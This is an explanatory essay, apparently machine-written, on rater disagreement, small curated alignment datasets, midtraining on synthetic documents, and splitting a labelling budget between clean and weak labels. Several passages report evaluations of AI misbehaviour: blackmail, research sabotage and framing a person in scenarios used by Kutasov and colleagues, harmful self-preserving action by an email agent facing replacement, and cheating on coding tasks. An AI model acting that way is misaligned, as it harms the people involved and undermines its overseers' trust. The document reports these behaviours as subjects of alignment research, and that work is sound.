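The first check is to have raters label a few items twice, which adds little work. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked people to label batches of 27 images and repeated two images in each batch to check attention and consistency. If a rater slips at random on 5% of yes-or-no labels, the two labels for a repeated item will match 90.5% of the time. A much lower match rate suggests that the rater is guessing or finds the items ambiguous. A higher rate rules out frequent slips, unless the rater remembers the first answer.

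The second check is harder to interpret. Raters can follow a rule they disagree with, so a fall in disagreement may mean that the new instructions cleared up a misunderstanding, or that they made everyone apply one side's concept. Asking raters for their reasons helps to tell which happened. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), raters explained each label, then judged in a second round whether the explanations supported the labels. This identifies labels with no valid explanation and keeps conflicting labels that each have one.

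Explanations can also reveal differences that don't show in the labels. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes "within-label variation", in which raters choose the same label for different reasons. Two reviewers may both label a snippet insecure, one because it leaks data and the other because it looks sloppy. Their agreement on that snippet doesn't show how they would label tidy code that leaks data.

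For the third check, developers need to know who gave each label. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) used such records from Community Alignment to find the preferences that varied most between people. Formatting was the most divisive, with most raters preferring lists to paragraphs but an estimated 18% preferring paragraphs. Whole datasets can differ in the same way. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while in HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Developers who mix these datasets are combining groups of raters with conflicting concepts.

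### Three reviewers against two

Suppose five reviewers label the same 1,000 code snippets, and each applies their own concept of "insecure" without mistakes. Three (60%) call a snippet insecure only if its own code contains a flaw. The other two (40%) also count snippets that call vulnerable code elsewhere. The two concepts give different labels for 100 snippets, which contain no flaw of their own but call code that does.

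The five reviewers vote three to two for "secure" on each of those 100. If the developers keep only the majority label, every label in the dataset follows the narrow concept, and the dataset doesn't show that two reviewers disagreed. For a learner that assumes a 5% rate of random errors, the 100 contested labels provide 294 nats of evidence for the narrow concept over the broad one.

The developers would not have seen the problem in the usual summary statistic either, which is how often two reviewers agree on average. Here it is 94%, about the same as if the reviewers shared one concept but each mislabeled about 3% of snippets at random. The individual votes distinguish the two cases. Random slips would produce about 137 four-to-one votes and only 9 three-to-two votes, with the minority changing from one vote to the next. Reviewers split between two concepts produce 100 three-to-two votes,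 with the same two people always in the minority.

This can happen without a fixed panel. If the developers drew new reviewers for each snippet from a large pool with the same 60–40 split, the majority verdict would follow the narrow concept on 68% of the contested snippets with five reviewers per snippet, and on 98% with 101. Paying for more reviewers makes the labels look cleaner and hides the minority's concept more completely.

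The developers could instead keep the distribution of the raters' labels by training the model to predict a 40% chance of "insecure" for the contested snippets, which is known as a soft label. The model still applies the narrow concept if the developers treat any prediction above 50% as "insecure", but it applies the broad one if they lower the cut-off to 30%. They can therefore choose between the concepts after training, as long as the raters disagree over only one question.

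A soft label built from votes also obscures how sure each reviewer was. A label of 40% could mean that two of five reviewers were certain or that all five were 40% sure. Collins and colleagues point out that a unanimous vote can also hide doubt, since raters who are each 51% sure that an image shows a frog will all answer "frog". They asked each person for probabilities instead. Labels from about 6 people per image trained classifiers about as well as votes from 51 people per image, with losses of 1.37 and 1.33 on new images, compared with 2.03 for ordinary single labels. Each person took longer to give a label, so the cost fell by less than the number of people did.

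Another option is to model the raters separately. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) traces this approach to a 1979 method that estimates each item's true label and each rater's reliability together. Used alone, that method would make the problem worse here because it assumes one true label per item. It would adopt the majority's verdict and treat the two minority reviewers as biased towards "insecure". *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about raters' backgrounds to remove careless labels while preserving systematic differences between groups. On synthetic data, it recovered the correct labels better than standard ways of combining votes.

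Modeling raters separately can also help predict what an individual wants. When Movva and colleagues learned each rater's preference between lists and paragraphs from up to 16 conversations, their model predicted that rater's other choices better, by up to 1.1 points on a standard measure. They personalized only formatting, because tailoring answers to people's politics could create echo chambers. For a question such as whether code is secure, developers would still have to decide which group's concept the model should apply.

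The simplest option is to drop the contested snippets. The remaining 900 labels are unanimous, but both concepts fit all of them, so prior support alone determines which one training selects. Dropping the contested snippets is safe only if the labelers disagreed because of careless mistakes, or if the developers can rely on pretraining to favour the right concept.

### Cleaner labels, further from the target

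Suppose the developers want the broad concept, because a function that calls vulnerable code can still endanger users. If one randomly chosen reviewer labelled each snippet, about 40 of the 100 contested labels would be correct and the dataset would be 94% accurate. Majority voting would make the labels perfectly consistent but reduce their accuracy to 90%. Dropping the contested snippets would make the remaining labels consistent and 100% accurate, but they would contain no evidence for the broad concept. Both methods improve a common measure of data quality without helping to select the broad concept.

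Majority voting can also make a mistake more common, because it corrects errors only on items where each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. In the earlier example, reviewers missed the subtle flaw in 140 of 200 distinguishing examples. If five reviewers each have a 70% chance of missing such a flaw, and they miss it independently, the majority will miss it 84% of the time. The number of correct labels among the 200 then falls from 60 to about 33, and the evidence for the human simulator rises from 236 nats to nearly 400.

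Real raters can also be consistent without being correct. The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues agreed well after correcting for chance, with scores from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. Nearly all of them passed attention checks, yet they missed factual errors, especially in assertive replies. In the programming task from Wen and colleagues, evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but at only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. A model trained to predict one evaluator's verdicts from another's would have had more to learn from their shared habits than from whether the programs were correct.

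Only a standard from outside the panel can show that a consistent preference is wrong. Chatbot Arena's voters fairly consistently voted against refusals, including refusals of plainly harmful requests. Movva and colleagues judged that this conflicted with what developers want and reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons that showed the pattern most strongly. A reward model's accuracy on a safety test, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other tests. A score as far below chance as 8.9% requires a consistent pattern in the labels, so the original labels were not noisy in the usual sense.

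### Noise or information

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise can point out that many questions have a right answer. If two out of five reviewers miss a security flaw, the code is not 40% secure. Soft labels would teach a model the reviewers' mistakes too, and a model that has to accept or reject a piece of code needs a single answer. Removing random errors also lets a model learn as much from fewer labels.

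A counterargument is that most disagreement isn't error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which found disagreement in over 30% of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure annotation error. Yet the major public preference datasets mostly keep one label per comparison, either from a single rater or from a combined vote. If the target concept is meant to reflect the values of a varied public, a dataset with only the majority's answers represents a different concept.

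The two positions are compatible once developers say what the target is. On a factual question, the minority may be mistaken, but contested items are still more likely than unanimous ones to be distinguishing examples. They are the ones to send to an expert, because a majority vote would settle them without adding any information. On a question of values, an expert has no special authority, so the developers have to choose a concept or let users choose. In either case, they need the individual votes and the raters' identities, which they can't recover from a majority label.

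Developers may also be able to turn some shared mistakes into visible disagreements by choosing different raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback is most sycophantic when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the replies, because that person shares any misconception in it. A rater who didn't write the prompt might not share that misconception.

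## Small curated alignment datasets in practice

Developers who need a thousand examples can afford to keep every vote and send each contested item to an expert, but those who need a million can't. In 2023, researchers at Meta and three universities argued that about a thousand examples are enough to turn a pretrained model into a capable assistant.

### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment training mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment training.

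To test this, they fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from a public collection of language tasks. They kept only highly rated Stack Exchange answers of moderate length, and dropped those written in the first person. The prompts covered many subjects, but the replies all had the style of a helpful assistant.

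Crowdworkers compared the finished model, also called LIMA, with five other systems on 300 new prompts. They tended to prefer it to the same Llama model fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset's 52,000 machine-generated examples. On 65% of prompts, they rated its reply at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4, using the April 2023 version of each.

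A handful of examples could greatly improve a particular behaviour. LIMA's original fine-tuning set had no conversations longer than one exchange, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in longer ones. After the researchers added 30 longer conversations to the set, it failed on 1 of 46. Thirty conversations seem too few to have taught this from nothing.

Zhou and colleagues also varied quality, diversity and quantity separately. They trained a smaller Llama model and had ChatGPT grade its replies for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The model scored half a point higher when trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers than on 2,000 unfiltered ones. The filtered answers also gave better results than 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. Using up to 16 times as many filtered answers brought no improvement.

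### What the preferences could not show

These experiments measured which replies people and ChatGPT preferred, not how a model behaves where its labels are wrong. Nobody deliberately added errors to the training data or counted the errors in Alpaca's 52,000 examples, so LIMA's success can't be credited to more accurate labels. Hosking and colleagues also found that raters miss factual errors in confident replies. A model that had learned to "write like a popular forum answer" could have done as well in the comparison as one that had learned to "write what is true and useful".

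LIMA's safety results came closest to testing two competing concepts, "help with anything" and "help unless it would do harm". Only 13 of the 1,000 training prompts were toxic or malicious, and the replies to these refused some or all of the request. For nearly all the other prompts, both concepts would lead to the same reply. LIMA answered 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. For example, when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog to keep it quiet, LIMA recommended a drug and began to explain how to give it.

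### Prompts and small reasoning sets

If alignment training only brings out a style, a prompt might bring it out too. URIAL, a prompt by Lin and colleagues, puts instructions and three sample exchanges before the user's question, without changing the model's weights. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested it on pretrained Llama 2 7B with questions about controversial topics. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The pretrained model scored 2.21, the same model with URIAL 4.00, and the official chat version 4.78. The prompt closed about 70% of the gap in helpfulness and nearly the same share in factual accuracy.

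The researchers then tried to make the pretrained model reproduce the chat model's replies. Their best prompt contained the chat model's replies to similar questions and a summary of its reply to the question at hand. They scored the overlap in vocabulary between two replies from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). The closest of five attempts scored 0.33 on one set of questions and 0.31 on another. The chat model's own replies to the same question scored 0.34 and 0.36 against each other on the same two sets.

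Lake and colleagues conclude that alignment training captures useful behaviour the pretrained model already had, without extending it. However, their best prompt revealed the content of the reply, and they compared the best of five attempts with an average. Their results are good evidence that the pretrained model can write such replies, but weaker evidence that it would produce the same content unaided.

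*LIMO* (2025) extended the idea from style to reasoning. It reports that fine-tuning on 817 worked solutions produced a model that scored 57.1% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition and 94.8% on the MATH benchmark, with 1% of the data used for earlier fine-tuned models. According to the paper, this works only if pretraining has supplied the necessary knowledge and the solutions demonstrate how to use it. *LIMR* (2025) reports a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where training on 1,389 selected problems matched or beat training on the full set of 8,523.

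These projects selected for more than correctness. According to *Stop Overthinking* (2025), a survey of efficient reasoning, LIMO's creators chose questions for their difficulty and the range of knowledge they required, and chose solutions that were verified, well organized, and well explained. LIMR's method ranks problems by how much they contribute to learning. The MATH scores also call for some caution, because Wu and colleagues found that one Qwen model had memorized many of the MATH problems.

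### Style without substance

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They counted a change as superficial if it could be made by adjusting only the model's last layer, which converts the final activations into scores for the next word. They trained only this layer of a pretrained Llama 2 model to imitate the official chat version. The table gives their results for the 7B model. Lower harm scores are better.

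| Version of Llama 2 7B | Maths accuracy | Harm score | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 3.7% | 3.84 | 34% |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 4.63 | 42% |
| Given the URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 1.29 | 41% |
| New last layer only | 14.0% | 1.00 | 66% |
| Official chat model | 23.0% | 1.00 | 68% |

Across the 7B and 13B models, the new last layer reproduced all of the chat model's improvement in safety, but an average of only 78% of its improvement in truthfulness and 58% in mathematics. In one bakery problem that illustrates the shortfall in mathematics, the model with the new layer set out its working step by step, as the chat model did, and correctly found subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894 instead of $694.

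Fine-tuning on LIMA's examples gave the 7B model a worse harm score than it had before any fine-tuning. This is to be expected, because the dataset contains hundreds of demonstrations of helpfulness and only 13 of refusal. The perfect safety scores may also overstate how safe the models are. Chen and colleagues found that the pretrained and chat models differed most in roughly the first ten words or word fragments of a reply. A model that has learned to open with a refusal when a request is plainly harmful may still not recognize a disguised one.

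A stronger challenge to the hypothesis came from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned models from three families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant that they fitted for each model and task. If b were 5, for instance, every doubling of the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.15. When they sorted the mistakes in mathematics and multi-step questions by type, formatting had stopped improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning continued to improve.

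They also trained two copies of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples each, one from LIMA's dataset and the other from a set of grade-school maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new maths problems and the other copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the replies using the LIMA study's instructions, it chose the LIMA copy's reply 84.4% of the time and the more accurate copy's 0.24% of the time. On the multi-step questions, however, it usually chose the more accurate model.

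This is strong evidence against the claim that a few examples bring a model to its best performance on any task. It is less clear that the extra examples taught new abilities. When b is greater than 1, each example adds less accuracy than the one before. Donoway and colleagues expect each example to contribute more than the last for a while when training teaches a skill, although they measure information rather than accuracy. The test questions also resembled the training questions, so the results do not show which concept a model would apply to different kinds of questions.

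### The hypothesis in 2026

Part of the dispute came from the vagueness of words such as "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model weights θ

The program can contain a compressed prompt, set of training examples or set of weight changes, so different kinds of evidence for the hypothesis can be measured on the same scale. Under the hypothesis, having a pretrained model reduces the program needed for many tasks from very long to short.

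The programs they found were often very short. One of 4,358 bits, about as much as a paragraph of plain text, raised the pretrained model Olmo3 32B to 72.2% on grade-school maths. None of the pretrained models they tested had scored above 29.6% without help. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%, and much longer ones added little. But SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best maths score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. After its developers fine-tuned it for general use, about one kilobyte was enough. The developers' training data, which included practice questions for the same test, may explain part of that change.

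Under this definition, a task can need little information for a good score but a great deal for an excellent one, so the steady gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found do not refute the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reject the restriction to the last layer. For Olmo3 7B, retraining that layer gave longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives. Their program lengths are upper limits, since a shorter program might always exist.

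Developers may need many labels to find even a short program. The measure counts the length of the finished program but not the data or the trial and error used to find it. Picking one concept out of 1,000 takes only 10 bits, but developers still need evidence about which one to pick. If two concepts give the same answers on every test question, programs that select either one will get the same score.

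### Removing the confounds

A curated dataset usually differs from a larger one in several ways besides its error rate. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Stack Exchange and wikiHow may differ in more than diversity. Their quality filter also removed answers that were short or written in the first person. The table lists the main alternative explanations for a small set's advantage and a way to rule out each one.

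| Possible explanation | How to rule it out |
|---|---|
| More varied prompts | Draw both sets from one source and give them the same mix of topics |
| More useful questions | Use the same questions in both sets |
| A better or more consistent style | Match the replies for length, tone and layout |
| A stronger author | Have the same person or model write both sets of replies |
| A judge who rewards style | Score replies against known answers, including on distinguishing examples |

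Researchers could hold all of these constant and replace some of the correct replies with wrong ones, at random in one version and in a predictable pattern in another. They could then enlarge each noisy set and test whether training on it works as well as training on the clean one. Zhou and colleagues' comparisons did not isolate errors this way.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic improved the replies in a dataset that already showed the right behaviour. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. They then trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, selected because the model had resisted the temptation. This reduced the rate only to 15%.

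For another version, they instructed the model to be open about its uncertainty, avoid deception and the like while it wrote the training replies. They removed these instructions before training and again kept only the transcripts in which the model resisted. The best of these datasets reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The difference remained when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every set. Every transcript in both versions showed the right action, so fewer wrong actions cannot explain the gain. The better replies were more likely to include ethical reasoning.

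About 3 million tokens (words or word fragments) of conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios. The most important step in preparing the conversations was having Claude rewrite each reply to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. In this case, the small set's advantage came largely from better-written replies.

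One possible reason is that an explanation rules out concepts that the action alone would also fit. A model that declines to blackmail an engineer may be acting on "respect people's privacy" or on "behave well when this looks like a test". If the reply explains why blackmail would wrong the engineer, it fits the first concept much better than the second. This would also help explain why training on test-like scenarios alone reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in Kutasov and colleagues' broader audits.

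### Changing the prior with synthetic text

Other researchers have instead trained models on large volumes of text about how AI systems behave. They add this text during pretraining or midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model continues to learn from ordinary-looking documents.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One model's training text included about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. The researchers asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents did so 9% of the time. On questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.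 Removing most text about AI from the training data lowered the two rates less, to 31% and 22%.

Part of the difference remained after both models received the same fine-tuning. With a prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time, while the model trained with the added documents did so 9% of the time. Developers may not need to start from scratch, because adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Tice and colleagues measured misbehaviour only with multiple-choice questions and did not test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning.

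In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test on a model the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs, another on as many about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and similar problems, with no safety training. On the multiple-choice questions from the earlier study, the copies ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic chat tests, the good and bad documents mostly had similar effects, and both copies did at least as well as the third. On agentic tasks, such as coding problems that the models could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

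OpenAI suggests the documents may have made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, however the AIs in them behaved. About 340 million tokens may also have been too few. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefit of documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible because that training rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems.

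### How the two approaches fit together

In the Bayesian account, documents can lower the prior barrier, and fine-tuning examples supply the evidence to overcome it. This would explain why 1,000 fine-tuning examples can align a model when hundreds of millions of tokens of documents sometimes fail to.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same statements, such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie". Afterwards, the first favoured affordable options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The cheese statements fitted both values, so the prior support from the documents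 determined which value each copy applied to other topics.

The same method also reduced a more serious problem, harmful behaviour by a model that works as a company's email agent and learns that it may be replaced. Training on documents and then fine-tuning reduced the rate of this behaviour from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither stage alone reduced it nearly as much. With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to behave equally well. However, when the fine-tuning replies included written reasoning, one model did almost as well without the documents once it had enough examples, as the account predicts.

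A few contrary examples can also outweigh a large amount of earlier training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a task in which a model assigns trading crews to voyages. The model could follow a charter, which gives work to the qualified crew with the fewest recent voyages, or pick the cheapest crew. They trained a model on 190 million tokens that included documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both rules chose the same crew. On new cases where the rules disagreed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) instead showed a dispatcher picking the cheapest crew against the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

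If those percentages reflect the odds between the two rules, the 164 examples shifted the odds by about 4.1 nats. That is 0.025 nats per example, compared with 2.94 nats per example for an ideal learner that assumes a 5% error rate. The examples still outweighed the documents because the documents' initial advantage was small. The result comes from a simple invented setting, and the researchers ran most conditions only once, but the pattern held for three models and a wide range of document volumes.

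Midtraining can also teach a model something new, since no model could have known the charter beforehand. Midtraining worked less well for rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. The midtraining documents raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Both models fully learned the rules that the examples demonstrated.

Developers would not have noticed the effect of the 164 examples by talking to the model. The version that now usually picked the cheapest crew could still recite the charter, and endorsed it about as often as the version whose choices followed the charter.

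## Dividing a budget between clean and cheap labels

Most teams can split a budget between clean and noisy labels. Hilton suggested in *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* that developers may do this. Mallen and Belrose tested how the split affects a fine-tuned model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions.

### The experiment

Mallen and Belrose turned standard language tests into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given sentence is the right ending for a short passage. The clean labels were the correct answers supplied with each test. The cheap, weak labels were predictions from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on 8,000 correct answers for each task. The student was Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model 16 times as large as Qwen.

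A clean label cost one unit of budget and a weak label a tenth of a unit. These prices are assumptions, and they leave out the 8,000 correct answers used to train the weak labeller. Those answers would have cost about twice the largest budget.

The student trained on weak labels first, then on clean labels for different questions. Each stage ended when results on a separate validation set stopped improving, and the validation labels counted toward the budget. The student had a new output layer with random starting weights, so it had to learn from the labels how to answer at all.

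The table shows the best accuracy for each budget, averaged over three tasks on which guessing would score 50%.

| Budget | Accuracy | Weak share of labels | Approximate purchase | Share of money spent on weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% | 170 weak | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% | 650 weak | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% | 1,220 weak, 135 clean | 47% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% | 420 weak, 980 clean | 4% |
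| 4,097 | 87% | 0% | 4,100 clean | 0% |

The last two columns are calculations from the reported shares. If a share w of the labels is weak and each weak label costs c units, weak labels take up this share of the money:

cw / (cw + 1 − w)

The calculations assume that the researchers spent each budget in full, and use shares rounded to the nearest 10%. A reported 90% could be anything from 85% to 95%, so at a budget of 257, between 36% and 66% of the money may have gone to weak labels.

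### Three regimes

Mallen and Belrose call a budget quantity-dominant if all of it should go to weak labels. On average over five tasks, budgets up to 64 units were quantity-dominant. Sixty-four clean labels, some of them reserved for validation, are too few to train the student properly. The same budget buys 640 weak labels, which are correct often enough to push the student in the right direction.

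In the mixed regime, from 256 to 512 units, developers can afford enough weak labels to bring the student close to the best performance it can reach with weak labels alone. Clean labels can still correct some errors after more weak labels have stopped helping much. The budget is too small to rely entirely on clean labels, so the best plan is to buy many weak labels and some clean ones.

In the quality-dominant regime, which starts at a budget of about 1,024 units, clean labels alone can train the student nearly to its limit, and money spent on weak labels is wasted. Averaged over the three tasks in the table, the best split at 1,025 units still includes a few weak labels, but they account for only about 4% of the spending.

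With a budget of 257 units, the mixture reached 77%, at least 14 points better than clean labels alone and at least 3 points better than weak labels alone. These minimums come from the paper's results at other prices for weak labels. When weak labels cost half a unit each, the best result for 257 units was 63%. Clean labels alone could not have done better than that, since their price was the same. When weak labels cost a hundredth of a unit, 65 units could buy 6,500 of them, and the best result was 74%. At the standard price, 257 units buy only 2,570 weak labels, so weak labels alone could not have beaten 74%. At 1,025 units, clean labels alone reached 80% and the mixture 82%, a difference no larger than the usual variation between runs.

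Cutting the price of a weak label from 0.1 to 0.01 units raised accuracy only at the smallest budgets, from 60% to 70% at 17 units and from 70% to 74% at 65 units. At budgets of 257 units or more, accuracy stayed the same to the nearest percentage point.

### Why clean labels come last

The order of the labels wouldn't matter under Bayes' rule, because the evidence adds up. But gradient descent can partly overwrite what a network learned earlier, so the labels in the last stage may have more influence than their number suggests. Mallen and Belrose tested only one order, with the clean labels last.

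Older work supports the same sequence. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on eight language tasks with weak labels from sources such as keyword rules. Elaborate methods for resisting label noise were barely better than fine-tuning on the weak labels and then on the clean ones, even with only five clean examples per class. Without clean labels for choosing settings and stopping points, every method they tried did about as well as the raw weak labels or worse.

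A small clean set can remain useful next to a much larger weak one. *A Novel Technique for Robust Training of Deep Networks* (2025) classifies satellite images using nine weak labels for every clean one. It got its best results only when it kept the clean labels in the training set, rather than using them just to estimate the weak labels' error rates.

### What moves the boundaries

The mixed regime became less pronounced when a 4-billion-parameter model supplied the weak labels, because better weak labels achieved more on their own.

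The number of clean labels needed also depends on the task. On most of the classification tasks that Zhu and colleagues tested, about 10 to 20 clean examples per class were enough for ordinary fine-tuning to beat one of the best noise-resistant methods trained on thousands of weak labels. Many of these tasks were simple, such as judging whether a film review is positive. In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark with more classes, uneven class sizes and questions that require expertise. In many of its settings, developers would need more than 1,000 clean labels to match carefully written labelling rules. The difference may arise because pretraining strongly supports the concept of a positive review but gives less support to specialist distinctions.

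Larger student models needed fewer clean labels. Mallen and Belrose tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, with weak labels that were 70% accurate. Even 1,024 clean examples did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama 3 8B, while 256 brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached high accuracy with 16 clean examples and 92% with 10, the fewest that the company's fine-tuning service accepted, so the researchers could not find a budget at which weak labels were worth buying for it.

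The GPT-4o-mini result is weaker evidence about model size than it looks, because OpenAI had already trained the model to answer questions and the researchers had to keep its existing output layer instead of starting with a random one. They describe their results as only weak evidence that the mixed regime persists at smaller budgets as models grow.

Putting two worked examples before every question also raised accuracy, from 70% to 75% at a budget of 65 units and by 0 to 3 points at the other budgets. This prompt helped most when there were few clean labels and no weak ones. With 257 clean labels, students given the prompt averaged 73%, although individual results varied by about 10 points, while students without it reached at most 63%. A short prompt can therefore partly replace weak labels.

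The quality of the fine-tuning labels mattered a great deal, but using clean or weak labels in the prompt made little difference. The researchers think the prompt makes the task more prominent in the student's activations. Two examples show what kind of question is coming and what the answers "0" and "1" stand for, and a wrong label removes little of that information. Fine-tuning changes the weights until the student reproduces the labels, so the student can also learn any pattern in their errors. It may even learn to ignore the labels in the prompt, since they contain no information about the answer to the next question. Prompting could not replace fine-tuning, because worked examples without it never raised accuracy above 58%.

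Another way to get more from the budget is uncertainty sampling, or buying clean labels for the questions where the student's predictions are least certain after the weak stage. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a budget of 257 units but made no difference with 1,025. However, clean labelling can't begin until the weak stage has finished.

EleutherAI used the same two models and only weak labels to test the confidence loss that had worked so well for OpenAI's largest students. It beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

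### Newer models and real prices

Later studies have compared cheap and expensive labels on newer models, though none described here repeats the original experiment exactly. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on preference comparisons. They estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30, whereas AI models could write and judge a new one for one or two cents. An AI judge then compared the fine-tuned models' replies with reference replies.

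For helpfulness, most of the improvement from synthetic data came with the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then the gains levelled off. A budget of $400 buys about 39,000 synthetic comparisons but only 307 human ones, and models trained on so few human comparisons hardly improved. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models did better than their best result with synthetic data. In summarization, none of them did. The helpfulness results fit the quantity-dominant regime at small budgets and the quality-dominant regime at large ones.

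The researchers found no regime in which mixing the two sources worked best. They divided $13,000 between the sources, spending 95–99% of it on human data, and almost every mixture did worse than the better source alone. But they trained on both sources together instead of training on the human data last. On helpfulness, $13,000 of human data also did well by itself, so a mixture had less room to improve the results.

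A small, expensive dataset can make a model worse. Before fine-tuning, the judge preferred Qwen2.5-7B's summaries to the reference summaries 41% of the time. This fell to 20% after training on 230 human comparisons, and returned to the starting level only with about 6,000. Human labels can also be noisy. One dataset, which inferred preferences from Reddit scores, made all three models less helpful than before training. An AI model labelled the synthetic data and another judged the results, so any preferences the two share would have favoured the synthetic data.

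In a study of German TikTok comments, the cheap labels were about as good as the expensive ones. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained four small language models to detect hostility towards immigrants. The 3,800 labels from crowdworkers cost $316, and about 25,000 from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $28. Models trained on 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels scored about the same as those trained on the human labels, or slightly better. When trained on all 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels, three of the four models beat the versions trained on human labels.

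Every AI labeller the researchers tried flagged comments about border control 45 to 63 percentage points more often than people did. This systematic error had little effect on the average accuracy scores because such comments were rare. But it would dominate the results if a party or a government used the classifier mainly on debates about borders.

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained a linear probe on 500 human comparisons from HH-RLHF, used it to label about 50,000 more pairs cheaply, and fine-tuned models on the result. For four of five models, this worked better than fine-tuning on the 500 comparisons directly. Direct fine-tuning became the better method somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. This crossover resembles the one in the original experiment, although HH-RLHF's human labels are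 themselves noisy; its raters agreed only about 63% of the time.

The better source can also depend on the test. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) trained models to find the accounting rules that apply to a passage, using either 1,616 human-checked pairs or 4,930 pairs on which three AI models agreed. The human-checked pairs gave better results on rules seen in training, and the AI-labelled pairs gave better results on unseen rules. The test had only 25 unseen rules, so the differences could be due to chance.

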